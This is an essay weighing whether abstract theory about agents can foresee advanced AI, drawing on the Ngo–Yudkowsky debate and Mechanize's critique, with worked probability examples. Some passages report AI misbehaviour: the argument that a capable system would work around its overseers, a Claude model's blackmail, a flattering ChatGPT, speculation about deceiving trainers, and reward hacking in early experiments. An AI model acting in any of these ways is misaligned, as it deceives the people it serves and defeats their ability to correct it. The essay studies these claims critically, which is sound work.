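# What separated successful from failed theoretical predictions, and whether AI theory resembles them

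## The question and the terms it needs

Researchers disagree about how far theory can describe AI systems that nobody has built yet. Some use general principles about goals, planning and choice to predict how AI systems far more capable than people would behave. They cite cases in physics where scientists calculated that something must exist, such as the planet Neptune, before observers found it. Others reply that this comparison is too generous, because physicists had exact laws and a long record of checked results, and theorists of advanced AI have neither. Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on the risks of advanced AI, argued about this in part of a written debate in 2021.

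If the reasoning from principles is sound, it gives warning of a danger before an accident happens, but if it isn't, governments and companies could spend years guarding against the wrong thing. The disagreement is partly about AI, but much of it is about what makes any theory believable before the evidence is available, an old question with its own vocabulary.

### Terms for judging a theory

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) sets out the older philosophical usage, in which a *prediction* is a consequence of a theory that nobody had yet verified when the theory's author proposed it. An *accommodation* is a consequence that people already knew to be true, whether the author built the theory to fit it or noticed the fit afterwards. Suppose a plumber sees a damp patch on a ceiling and says that a joint under the bath upstairs is cracked. The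 cracked joint is a prediction, because nobody has checked it. The damp patch is an accommodation, because she had already seen it and any theory of hers had to explain it. A prediction in this sense need not be about the future, since the joint may have cracked weeks ago.

If the plumber had said only that water was getting in from somewhere, she could hardly have been wrong. The philosopher Karl Popper wanted confirmations to count only when they came from *risky predictions*, which rule out most of what might happen and so would probably fail if the theory were false. "A cracked joint under the bath" is fairly risky, because the leak could be in many other places, or there could be no leak at all.

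Checking a theory requires an *observable*, a quantity that somebody can measure and compare with the value the theory implies. The plumber's observable could be how far the water meter moves overnight with every tap shut. The reading bears on her theory only if the meter works and nobody flushed the toilet during the night. These assumptions are part of the *background theory*, which is everything a prediction needs besides its main hypothesis. Ideally, people have tested the background theory elsewhere.

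How well data support a hypothesis depends on background theory more than it first appears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Colin Howson. An urn holds black and white tickets in an unknown proportion, and someone draws a ticket, notes its colour, puts it back and repeats this many times. If 300 of 1,000 draws come up black, it is reasonable to conclude that about 30% of the tickets are black, give or take three percentage points. This hypothesis comes straight from the data, so it accommodates them, yet the data support it very well. They do so because of the background theory that each draw has the same chance of coming up black, whatever came before. If the person drawing could feel the difference between the tickets, that theory might not hold, and the same 300 black draws would support the hypothesis much less.

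How strongly a result supports a theory depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the result if the theory is true divided by its probability if the theory is false. Suppose the meter moves overnight in 90 of every 100 flats with a leaking pipe, and in 3 of every 100 without one. The likelihood ratio of a moving meter is then 90 divided by 3, or 30. A result that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and does not support the theory, even if it fits the theory well. This is the problem with the plumber's safe statement that water is getting in from somewhere.

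A likelihood ratio is not yet a probability. One also needs a *base rate*, the share of theories of some kind that turn out true, or of predictions of some kind that come true. If the plumber's leak theories have proved right in one house out of five, her base rate is one in five. Probability theory joins the two by a simple rule:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

A probability of one in five is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 30 gives odds of 30 to 4, or a probability of about 88%. If her leak theories had been right in only one house out of a hundred, seeing the meter move would raise the probability to only about 23%, and a sensible owner would hesitate to take up the bathroom floor.

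The base rate comes from a *reference class*, the group of past cases compared with the new one. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor illustrate this with car insurance in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the record of other drivers in the same city, and can narrow the group by age or type of car. Narrowing makes the cases more alike but leaves fewer of them. That tradeoff is acceptable with millions of drivers, but much worse when the whole class has a dozen cases or when people can't agree on which cases belong in it.

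### Two things called AI theory

People use "AI theory" for two bodies of work whose methods have little in common, and they can easily confuse evidence for one with evidence for the other.

One body of theory consists of arguments about agents, which are systems that choose actions to bring something about. Its main tool is *expected utility theory*. Under this theory, a consistent agent acts as if it assigned a value to every possible outcome, weighted each value by the outcome's probability, and picked the action with the highest total. For an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*, the total is the sum of P(*o* given *a*) × U(*o*), where P is the probability and U is the value, or utility. For example, someone deciding whether to take an umbrella might rate getting soaked at −10 and carrying the umbrella at −2. If the chance of rain is 30%, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected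 utility of −3, so she takes it, but if the chance is 10%, the expected utility is −1 and she leaves it.

Expected utility theory describes the pattern in people's choices and doesn't assume that they do the calculation each time. The usual argument for it is that an agent without such a pattern can be exploited. For example, an agent that preferred apples to pears, pears to plums, and plums to apples would pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit it started with and less money. In his debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky also described the theory more simply, saying that people want some things more than others, think some outcomes are more likely than others, and act on the two together.

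The other main idea is *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. Someone saving for a boat and someone saving for medical school would both like a pay rise. Together, the two ideas lead to roughly this argument. Training AI systems to solve hard new problems tends to produce systems that choose actions for their consequences. Such systems would behave more or less as expected utility theory describes. Whatever outcome they favoured, they would usually get more of it if they had more resources and nobody could switch them off.

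This argument uses expected utility theory, which is mathematical, but it is a *verbal argument*, meaning that it predicts a direction or a kind of behaviour without giving a number. The theory does not specify what values a trained system would have or how closely its choices would fit the pattern.

The second body of work is a mathematical theory of how neural networks learn, and understanding it requires some idea of how engineers train them. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. Engineers set the weights at random, run examples through the network and compare its outputs with the right answers. A formula called the *loss* turns the size of the mistakes into a single number. Calculus gives the gradient of the loss, the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and the training program moves all the weights a short step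 in the opposite direction. Training consists mostly of repeating this step, a method called *gradient descent*. If θ is the weights, L the loss and η the step size, then each step sets new θ = old θ − η × gradient of L.

A network with a single weight *w* is enough to illustrate this. Suppose its output is *w* times its input, and the loss is the square of the error. The only training example is an input of 2 with the right answer 6. At *w* = 1, the output is 2, the loss is 16 and the gradient is −16. With a step size of 0.1, the first step moves *w* to 2.6 and reduces the loss to 0.64. The second moves *w* to 2.92 and reduces the loss to below 0.03. The weight is approaching 3, which gives the right answer, although nobody wrote that value into the program.

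A *language model* is a neural network trained to predict the next word in a text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every fragment of a word) that might come next. The loss is high when it assigned a low probability to the actual next word. Developers then train it further on sample answers and with rewards for good results, which can turn it into a chatbot or an agent that carries out tasks on a computer.

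*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who train a model know the update rule exactly and can record every weight and gradient at every step. It attributes the difficulty of theory to complexity, since billions of weights all affect one another and nobody knows how to describe the data simply. Learning theorists therefore look mostly for regularities in summary quantities. One is *generalization*, how well a trained model does on data it did not see in training. This work has also produced *scaling laws*, fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, its data or the amount of computation used to train it. These are observables in the full sense, and a theorist who predicts one incorrectly can find out within days.

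A learning theorist could predict a network's error to three decimal places without knowing whether the finished system would resist a shutdown. And an argument about power-seeking, if it is right, should also hold for a capable agent that contains no neural network. The two bodies of theory would come together if a mature theory of learning gave work on AI safety a rigorous foundation, which Simon and colleagues hope for and list as a goal.

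### Three views, and where they part

Yudkowsky is most confident in arguments about agents. He thinks that a few simple ideas about planning and choice, once properly understood, hold in cases very different from the ones that suggested them. His essay *Einstein's Arrogance* is about who could know that a theory is correct before the experiment.

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, have almost no confidence in theoretical predictions about superintelligent machines. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they ask that a theory about future AI systems also make testable predictions about earlier ones, and they think Yudkowsky's theory does not. They agree that demanding direct evidence about superintelligent machines would be unreasonable.

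Simon and colleagues hold a third view, that theory about how networks train can earn trust much as theory did in physics, through exact calculation and repeated measurement. This view is compatible with either of the other two, because it concerns the other body of theory. The post *is ai physical* questions it, warning that physicists tend to overvalue simplicity and that habits of thought that serve them well may not carry over to systems full of messy web data and hidden engineering details.

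People who hold these views disagree largely because they have different ideas about what made the great predictions of the past credible. It may have been the simplicity and breadth of the underlying idea, in which case arguments about agents might have the same virtue. Or the predictions may have been credible because they drew on a background theory already tested to many decimal places and concerned something people could measure. A theory of agents would then need substitutes for both.

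A theory can gain less support from fitting a known fact than from predicting a new one. The rule about odds has no term for when a fact became known, but people who know the answer can adjust a theory until it fits, often without noticing, and then the fit would have appeared whether or not the theory was true. Expected utility theory, for example, fits a great deal of ordinary human behaviour, but everyone already knew that people want things and make plans to get them.

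Arguments from the history of science also suffer from *selection bias*, the distortion that arises when the cases we hear about are not a fair sample. Failed predictions are often forgotten, so anyone who cites a famous success of theory needs some idea of how many equally confident predictions failed.

We also have to decide which past theories AI theory resembles. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that human extinction caused by AI has no reference class. Theories about AI, however, can be compared with many past theories. Yudkowsky's side tends to compare them with physics. But evolutionary biologists also reason from what an ideal agent would do. They build *optimality models*, which calculate how an organism would behave if it did best by some measure under stated constraints. Economists have long worked from expected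 utility, and machine learning has its own theoretical record. The base rate of success could differ considerably among these fields, and arguments about agents need not belong in the same reference class as the mathematics of learning.

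## The case that abstract theory can foresee advanced AI

In September 2021, Ngo asked Yudkowsky for successful predictions that somebody had made with expected utility theory, and the two got stuck. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong thing to ask of the theory. He explained why most clearly afterwards, in the comments under the published transcript, where he argued that expected utility is a different kind of idea from Newton's gravity and that people should trust it on different grounds.

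Newton's law of gravity is an empirical theory. Planets might have moved otherwise, so astronomers had to check it against observation, and they found Neptune close to where calculations based on the law had placed it. Arithmetic is logically true, so it needs no such test, and experience can only tell us which things it applies to. If you put two drops of water next to two others and end up with one puddle, you learn that drops run together and are bad things to count, but you haven't refuted 2 + 2 = 4.

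Yudkowsky groups expected utility with arithmetic and probability theory. This seems right for the mathematical core of expected utility, a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about an agent choosing between gambles. Suppose the agent can rank any two gambles, never ranks them in a circle, and treats no outcome as infinitely better or worse than another. Suppose also that mixing the same third gamble into two others never changes which of the two it prefers. Then there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Because the theorem has been proved, an observation could show only that some agent breaks one of the conditions, not that the theorem is false.

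Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discuss the theorem in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the official site of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They conclude that a mind either wastes resources somewhere or acts as though it had probabilities and a utility function. They add that no finite mind is perfectly efficient, so real minds only come near the ideal.

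Yudkowsky thinks the right question is how we know that a real system comes close to the abstraction. He compares Ngo to someone who demands that Newton prove calculus is powerful, instead of asking how Newton knows that the planets follow these particular equations. On this view the theorem itself is not in doubt, so the argument depends entirely on whether the theorem applies to real systems. Ngo doubts that the idea is precise enough to apply to large neural networks.

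### Reasoning from facts everyone knows

Yudkowsky's evidence in the debate was mostly familiar. When Ngo asked about predictive successes in economics, Yudkowsky answered that the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence. Natural selection shaped human brains on the savanna, and those brains later took people to the moon, although nothing on the savanna had rewarded spaceflight. He thinks this happened because planning, or choosing actions by their expected results, is a simple pattern, even though the brain that does it is complicated. In his view, a simple pattern can carry over between situations that have little in common.

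Yudkowsky conceded that the theory rarely yields anything new, because people have usually noticed its consequences already. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which implies that humans will enjoy sex. To an imagined sceptic who objects that this is common sense, he replied that without natural selection, animals might just as well have wanted to roll down hills. That humans enjoy sex is much more probable if the evolutionary theory is true than if it is false, even though everybody has long known it. The comparison supports expected utility less well. Any account of the mind that includes wants and beliefs implies that people pursue what they want, so seeing them do so cannot favour his account over the others.

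He also predicted in advance that a large neural network trained until it solves many novel problems will value features of outcomes to varying degrees and treat some futures as more likely than others. By default, he said, it will roughly multiply value by likelihood when it divides limited resources between conflicting plans. This is a prediction in the strict sense, but words like "roughly" mean that a wide range of results would fit it.

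Yudkowsky argues against waiting for better evidence. He counts natural selection and human beings as the only two major data points on general optimizers (processes that can achieve results across many unrelated kinds of problem), and we have already seen what both do. He says that anyone who expects anything of advanced AI has to extrapolate from known facts, and that people who decline to do so out of modesty will rely on some unstated theory instead.

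Yudkowsky doesn't claim the certainty of physics. He told Ngo that if this were thermodynamics, he would call the other side's hope a perpetual motion machine and there would be no debate. He compares himself instead to someone lost in a forest who has worked out which way is north but shouldn't walk as confidently as if he had a map. Even so, he made a strong forecast. He put the chance that some unexpected good development would save humanity at less than 10%, largely because he thought people were too unprepared to take advantage of one.

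### Engines that seem to break the rules

Several readers defended Yudkowsky by comparing expected utility with thermodynamics. He made a similar comparison in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, where he told Horgan that Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating odds, is a kind of second law of thermodynamics for thinking.

The Carnot limit is the largest fraction of heat that an engine running between a hot and a cold body can turn into work. It equals 1 − (cold temperature ÷ hot temperature), with both temperatures measured from absolute zero, so the limit between 600 and 300 kelvin is one half. If an inventor demonstrates an engine that seems to reach 60% between those temperatures, a physicist looks for a hidden battery. One commenter called this the right reaction but said that enough such engines, or a rival theory that explained both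 the old and new results, would make a convincing case against the limit.

Another commenter went further, arguing that a strong enough direct case more or less cancels doubts about track records. The commenter's example was conservation of energy, which Emmy Noether proved follows from the fact that the laws of physics stay the same over time. Once you understand the proof, you can no longer coherently imagine our universe without conservation of energy. To change your mind, a critic would have to find a flaw in the proof or show that the laws do change over time, not just warn you that clever people often fall for beautiful theories.

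That principle is sound. The plumber's record of being right in one house out of five matters only until you open the ceiling and see the crack. But physicists have checked the premises of thermodynamics as well as its proofs. With AI agents, people accept the proof but disagree about the premise that a trained system comes close to meeting the theorem's conditions.

### A prediction about bacteria

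John Wentworth, a researcher who works on the theory of agents, gave Ngo something closer to what he had asked for. Bacteria can often convert one substance into another and back again, which is useful because their surroundings sometimes supply more of the first and sometimes more of the second. Suppose that turning A into B uses one unit of energy, and that turning B into A does too. Let *a*, *b* and *e* be the values to the cell of A, B and a unit of energy. If the cell runs only reactions whose outputs are worth at least as much as their inputs, then:

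- running A → B requires *b* ≥ *a* + *e*
- running B → A requires *a* ≥ *b* + *e*

Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≥ 2*e*, which is impossible if energy has any value, so the cell should suppress one of the two reactions. A cell that ran both would use up energy for no gain, like the fruit trader who pays for every swap.

This is easy to guess for two reactions, but Wentworth's claim covers any number at once. He predicts that at any given time, we can assign every substance a value so that the cell suppresses each reaction whose inputs are worth more than its outputs. More than one set of values may work, and the values can change with the cell's surroundings. A set of positive values that fits all the active reactions exists exactly when no combination of those reactions leaves the cell with less of some substance and no more of any other. A biochemist who knew which reactions were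 running could search for such values by computer.

So far, this is only utility theory. Probability comes in when an organism stores things for later. Suppose an animal behaves as if it gave famine a weight of 25% and plenty 75%. If fat is worth 8 in a famine and 2 in times of plenty, stored fat should be worth 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 2 = 3.5 now. A second stored resource, worth 1 in a famine and 5 in times of plenty, should be worth 4. The same weights should work for every stored resource. An animal that treated its fat as though famine had a weight of 25%, and the other resource as though famine had a weight of 60%, would fail this test.

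Wentworth expected some exceptions. Cells sometimes use energy to hold a concentration steady or to respond quickly, and a list of values for substances doesn't include that benefit. If a reaction seemed wasteful, biologists would first look for a function they had missed, much as the physicist looks for the battery. If they found none, Wentworth wrote, that would be a very big strike against the theory. Another commenter had worried that this fallback made the theory impossible to refute. The fallback doesn't quite do that, but it makes refutation slow, since someone can always propose looking longer.

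Wentworth had seen no experimental tests of the prediction when he made it. Even if it holds, it would be modest evidence for expected utility theory in particular, because a biologist who had never heard of the theory would also expect natural selection to remove waste. The prediction that weights are consistent across different stores is less obvious and would be a better test.

### Easy calls and hard calls

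A theory that gives no numbers can still foresee an outcome if the details don't affect it. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares call such outcomes easy calls. An ice cube dropped into a glass of hot water will melt, which is an easy call because almost all the paths the molecules could take lead to that result. Where each molecule will be in ten minutes is a hard call that nobody can work out. On the book's site, *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* adds an example from chess. Yudkowsky and Soares can't predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish, since they would have to play as well as it does, but they can easily predict that it will beat them.

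They also think it is an easy call that superhuman AI, if anyone builds it soon, would wipe out humanity. In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk searched the book for its easy calls and found some set in the past, such as a 1975 forecast that future chess programs would not throw away their queens. One of these calls failed, because Vesna Vulović survived a 1972 plane crash that anyone would have said was going to kill her. Quirk agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less persuaded that it would choose to, and thinks the physics examples hint at the confidence we have in natural laws.

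The examples are easy partly because people can count the possibilities. In a lottery that draws six numbers from 49, a ticket has one chance in about 14 million. Physicists can make a similar count for molecules in a glass. Nobody has a comparable count of the ways that training an AI system could turn out, so "almost all paths" is a judgment. We also know Stockfish's goal, because its programmers built it to win. The same reasoning implies that a superintelligence would probably get what it wanted, but Yudkowsky and Soares need a separate argument about what it would want.

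### Einstein's confidence

Yudkowsky's essay *Einstein's Arrogance* defends an answer Einstein gave when someone asked what he would have said if observations had contradicted general relativity, his theory of gravity. Einstein said he would have felt sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct.

The essay measures evidence in bits, where one bit is a likelihood ratio of 2. Suppose that finding the right equations takes 29.3 bits, enough to pick one candidate out of about 660 million. With 29.5 bits, Einstein would have thought his theory only slightly more likely than not. With ten more bits, the odds in its favour would be over 1,000 to 1. His evidence is unlikely to have fallen within that narrow range, so if he had enough to single out the equations, he probably had enough to be very sure of them. In a companion essay, *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky adds that Einstein had almost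 no experimental data, so he must have relied mostly on general principles in narrowing the candidates.

This assumes that evidence led Einstein to the equations. People also arrive at theories by hunches, and a lucky hunch may feel the same as an unlucky one. Einstein also made a wrong prediction about the bending of starlight, which he corrected only later. According to a later discussion thread on *Einstein's Speed*, astronomers planned to measure the bending between 1911 and 1915, and if they had succeeded, they would have falsified the prediction he had on record at the time. Anyone who uses the essay to defend a theory of AI first has to show that evidence picked out that theory.

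### Do trained systems come close?

Yudkowsky's question still needs an answer for AI, and he and Soares have a good one for the part of intelligence that consists of predicting. Suppose a system estimates an 80% chance of rain, and training rewards it by the probability it reported for whatever happened. Reporting 80% scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, but reporting 100% scores 0.8, so the system learns to exaggerate. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability instead, the system scores best by reporting its actual estimate. Reporting 80% then scores −0.50 on average, and reporting 99% scores −0.93. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that theorists knew this long before ChatGPT. Developers do train language models with the logarithm, so someone who knew the theory could have guessed the method in advance, though a method that engineers choose is easier to foresee than behaviour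 that nobody chose.

No such rule exists for what a system should aim at, so the argument about action is based on generality. A driver who has memorised one route is lost when the destination changes, while one who has learned the map can plan a new route. *The Road to Wanting* argues that planning becomes useful gradually, long before it reaches a human level, and that natural selection favoured it for this reason. AI companies want systems that can solve hard, unfamiliar problems, and *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* predicts that pursuing this goal will make AI systems more driven, citing OpenAI's o1 as an early sign.

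Planning ability alone doesn't make a system resist its operators. *Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities* tries to explain why a capable system would resist them anyway, by comparing an AI that lets people change its goals to one that believes the Earth is flat. Developers might train an AI to hold that false belief, but ships on the horizon, shadows and the orbits of planets would all contradict it, and a system that got better at reasoning would work out the truth. The authors argue that a capable system would likewise notice that its overseers were obstructing it and find a way around them.

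The comparison is weaker for goals than for beliefs. Evidence can correct a false belief, but a system that prefers its operators to stay in control isn't mistaken about anything. The theorem allows that preference as readily as any other because, as Yudkowsky and Soares say, it leaves the utility function completely open. They therefore also need evidence that training produces systems that plan well across many situations and does not give those systems a lasting preference for human control.

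## The case that arguments about advanced AI lack what made physics credible

Ngo's doubts come before any question about what training produces. When Yudkowsky told him to ask how we know that a real system comes close to the abstraction, Ngo replied that he first had to know whether the abstraction made sense outside a few artificial settings. The theorem about gambles is exact, but a real AI system's behaviour isn't already described as a set of gambles. Someone has to decide which of its actions count as choices, what the outcomes are and how far into the future they extend. Depending on those decisions, the same behaviour can look like consistent planning or like confusion.

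### Crisp ideas and evocative metaphors

Ngo thinks the hardest part is coming up with a theory clear enough to be wrong. He thinks most attempts to unify facts from many fields are too vague or incoherent for that, and work more like metaphors that suggest where to look. When a commenter asked how he thought expected utility theory would fail for AI, he likened the question to asking how fluid dynamics is wrong about the economy, given that money flows and an economy can be more or less turbulent.

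A simple result about fluids shows the problem with comparing an economy to one. If a pipe narrows to half its cross-section, the water in the narrow part moves twice as fast, because the same amount must get through every second. You can check that with a ruler and a stopwatch. But nobody knows what the cross-section of an economy is, so the result implies nothing about money, and no economic statistic could contradict it. Someone who likes the comparison could still call every crash turbulence and believe that this explained it.

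Ngo admitted he was exaggerating, since he does think the idea of choosing actions for their consequences captures something important. He gave cultural evolution as a more realistic example. Customs do spread and die out, but he regards calling this "evolution" as closer to a metaphor than to a basic truth, and he wouldn't rely on it in a world where AI systems shape the culture.

Outsiders often can't tell which kind of idea they are looking at. Ngo gave the example of the investor George Soros, whose theory of reflexivity describes how beliefs about a market change it. If Soros said that some event followed from the theory, Ngo couldn't check the derivation, and he felt much the same about Yudkowsky's claims. Ngo thought the best remedy would be a full explanation of the idea. Failing that, he wanted impressive advance predictions, which he didn't think Soros could supply. He compared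 this to asking people to bet, which helps separate real predictions from stories made up afterwards.

Ngo and Yudkowsky ran into this problem in their debate. Yudkowsky said that his theory makes the same kind of claims about things we can't verify yet as about things we can, and Ngo answered that any theory can do that. Yudkowsky said this was true only if someone derived the theory's predictions incorrectly. Ngo replied that they were disagreeing about whether Yudkowsky had derived his correctly. Physicists rarely have this argument about Newton's law, because two astronomers with the same measurements will calculate the same orbit.

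*Vet Abstractions*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, mainly criticises AI risk discussions for using unvetted abstractions. It argues that being able to write coherently with an abstraction is no reason to trust it, and recommends collecting examples and testing which of the abstract claims apply to them. A 2008 post, summarised by MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Test Near, Apply Far*, similarly advises that an idea about the far future should first prove useful on something close by.

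Yudkowsky thought Ngo was asking for something a true theory might be unable to give. He asked what surprising result should follow from such a simple idea and from no other theory. Ngo had offered applications of the central limit theorem, which explains why sums of many independent random quantities tend to follow a bell curve, as novel predictions of probability theory. Yudkowsky said that by this standard he could claim every algorithm that uses expected utility, but he thought this was too easy a way to score points. He was right, because a useful algorithm shows that the mathematics works when a programmer builds it in, and Ngo wanted to know whether it also describes systems that nobody built it into. Wentworth's prediction about bacteria suggests that Ngo's request was reasonable, because it specifies what to measure and what result would count against the theory.

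Even a crisp idea can mislead people about what will happen. Yudkowsky's early writing emphasized recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design, uses its greater ability to improve it again, and so on. But developers first made great progress by training large networks on far more hardware. Yudkowsky told Ngo that his argument was still correct about its own subject, but that other things were also true and happened first. Ngo pointed out that anyone who uses such an argument to forecast also assumes that nothing else will make it much less relevant. With that assumption included, the argument was wrong. Yudkowsky agreed and said that people should learn to state such assumptions explicitly.

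### Explaining everything afterwards

A theory is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. Barnett and colleagues call Yudkowsky and Soares's theory "functionally unfalsifiable" because they think it makes no testable predictions about anything before superintelligence. Testing such a theory would require building superintelligence, and if the theory were right, the test would kill everyone who could record the result.

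Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu also object to how Yudkowsky and Soares have handled surprises. Yudkowsky and Soares were writing about AI risk long before language models, but according to Barnett and colleagues they foresaw neither those models nor how easily companies would get them to behave in a friendly way. Each time, Yudkowsky and Soares said their theory had been compatible with the new facts all along. They may have reinterpreted their old claims, or the claims may always have been vague enough to fit anything, but either way the theory explains data only after the fact. Barnett and colleagues liken this to theology and contrast it with the belief in a flat Earth, which is false but at least starts from something people observed.

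Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training would make a chatbot sound friendly whatever its underlying goals, so its friendliness is weak evidence about those goals. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same could be said of anyone. A coworker who brings in cookies might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone. One could even say that most of the possible goals behind sharing cookies aren't generous, but we dismiss the poisoning theory because no specific evidence supports it.

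The comparison relies on what we already know about coworkers. People often bring food to work and almost none of them are poisoners, so the base rate is enough to judge the cookies safe without examining them. We have no record like that for machines smarter than people. But this doesn't help Yudkowsky and Soares much either. If a chatbot would sound friendly whether or not their theory is true, its friendliness has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds.

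The critics have a stronger case when the theory's defenders count only the results that support it. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour by AI systems, including blackmail by a Claude model and a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, and say the list looks just like what their theory predicts. (Their critics think the behaviour looks human rather than alien.) If bad behaviour makes the theory more likely, good behaviour must make it less likely. Suppose the theory has a 50% chance of being true, and the chance of serious misbehaviour in today's systems is 40% if it is true and 10% if it is false. Seeing the misbehaviour should raise the theory's probability to 80%, and not seeing it should lower the probability to 40%, a smaller change that defenders still have to count.

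A defender can say that the theory never predicted bad behaviour from weak systems. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) described AI systems that behave better as they grow more capable, until they are strong enough to turn on people. So at least one prominent pessimist predicted friendly behaviour years before ChatGPT, which answers part of the charge that the theory was adjusted afterwards to explain it. But optimists also expect friendly behaviour, so observing it doesn't favour either theory.

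Others defend the style of argument. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point reply on the forum LessWrong, treats Yudkowsky's love of metaphors as an unfortunate quirk that makes his arguments less well received but no less relevant to reality. That is a good defence wherever someone can restate the argument without the metaphor. A commenter on a January 2026 repost of the essay by Barnett and colleagues argued that some dangers will appear only in very capable systems, so we have to reason about them before we have data. If a person can work out how an AI might deceive its trainers, the commenter reasoned, a future AI might do it. The commenter added that when researchers do produce such behaviour in an experiment, people dismiss it as a toy example. These points support taking a danger seriously, but they fall far short of showing that it is almost certain to occur.

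### Predicting the end but not the path

Yudkowsky answers the demand for earlier predictions by saying it can be easier to predict where things will end up than how they will get there. This is sometimes true. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say when it will decay, but the chance that it survives an hour is less than one in a billion billion. Leonardo da Vinci guessed that people would fly because birds could, centuries before anyone built a working flying machine.

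An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can usually also say where it will appear in the sky beforehand, even if she can't say what colour it is. Climate scientists who project the climate of 2100 also project it for 2040 and 2070, and we would be suspicious if they didn't. People who predicted how many millions would have Covid-19 after five months also had a figure for two months, although they couldn't say how hard it would be to make a vaccine. The critic who collected these examples asked AI theorists only for the intermediate predictions that their particular theory implies, because whatever lets someone predict an outcome normally also lets them predict some of what happens before it.

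The atom example supports the critics more than it supports Yudkowsky. The rule that makes decay within an hour nearly certain also implies that half of a large sample will decay in the first minute and three quarters within two minutes, so a laboratory can test the rule within minutes. Da Vinci's guess that flight was possible had no such testable consequences, but it was also a much weaker claim. Barnett accepts the comparable claims that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous, but he objects to the claim that it is more than 80% likely to end in catastrophe this century unless the world pauses.

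The warning signs may come too late. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers can test their ideas only before an AI is able to kill everyone, although the ideas have to work once it is able to. Barnett and colleagues expect a long stage in between, in which AI systems resemble Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't easily take over the world. They say people will be able to see and correct problems during this stage. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also finds that Yudkowsky and Soares don't make clear why they expect a sudden change instead. If there is a middle stage, their theory should predict what we will see during it. If there isn't, they don't have to make those predictions, but they need evidence that the change will be sudden.

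### Untested compared with whom?

A result can test one theory against another only if they predict different results. Pessimists about AI have disagreed with many people who thought that machines with general intelligence were more than a lifetime away, or that AI would consist of tools rather than agents. Events could have proved the pessimists wrong on those points. But an optimist who also expected general, agent-like AI soon, and thinks it will turn out well, has so far made the same predictions as the pessimists, so neither theory has been tested against the other. One defender of the pessimists concluded from this that people use the charge of unfalsifiability as a cudgel, since either side could make it against the other.

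This reply works only to the extent that the two sets of expectations match. If one theory allows almost any result and another predicts a specific one, seeing that result is evidence for the second theory. Suppose an optimist was 95% sure in advance that companies could get chatbots to follow instructions, and a pessimist thought the chance was 50%. When the chatbots follow instructions, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.5, or 1.9 in the optimist's favour. That is modest evidence, but it means the two views are no longer equally untested.

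The pessimists did make some predictions about the years before superintelligence. A reader later extracted a list from *The Power of Intelligence*, a blog post that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2007. According to this list, an AI could earn money, be charismatic, act over the internet without a robot body and prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The reader thought these claims had aged very well but were hard to refute, since a dull chatbot would not have shown that no AI can be charismatic. The claims are also about what AI can do, which many optimists agreed on, and not about what goals it would have.

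Some people also credit Yudkowsky's institute with foreseeing that AI systems would find unintended ways of earning their rewards. A commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues traced the problem to a 1998 paper, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Its simulated cyclist earned a reward for riding towards a goal and lost nothing for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius. In a 2004 experiment, a Lego robot that was supposed to follow a track went forwards and backwards along one straight section. Researchers had therefore seen the problem before the institute existed and again in its early years. The prediction that it would continue was correct, but it didn't require a new theory of agents.

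Yudkowsky himself gives weight to other people's advance predictions. In a later conversation with Ngo, he counted the language model GPT-3 as some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, because Amodei seemed to have made something like a prediction about it.

### If the argument fails

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks many critics confuse a weak body of evidence with a weak idea. Before telescopes, nobody could have confirmed that other planets have moons, but that was no reason to think they had none. Missing evidence counts against a claim only if we should have found it by now if the claim were true. This would apply to a prediction that every AI as large as today's Claude would be obviously sociopathic. Another commenter replied that a person who had guessed right about the moons, among many equally plausible wrong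 guesses, would have been lucky. The two points are compatible, because the moons existed even though nobody yet had good grounds for being sure of it.

Harms also asks optimists to support their own confidence. He was answering a blogger called Bentham's Bulldog, who had divided the path to catastrophe into five stages, judged how likely humanity was to escape at each, and multiplied the chances of failing to escape:

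0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = about 2.6%

None of these five numbers comes from a measurement, and Harms shows how much the result depends on the choice of stages. If the stages are instead the next hundred years, and a 99% chance of humanity surviving each year feels about right, the chance of catastrophe over the century is 63%.

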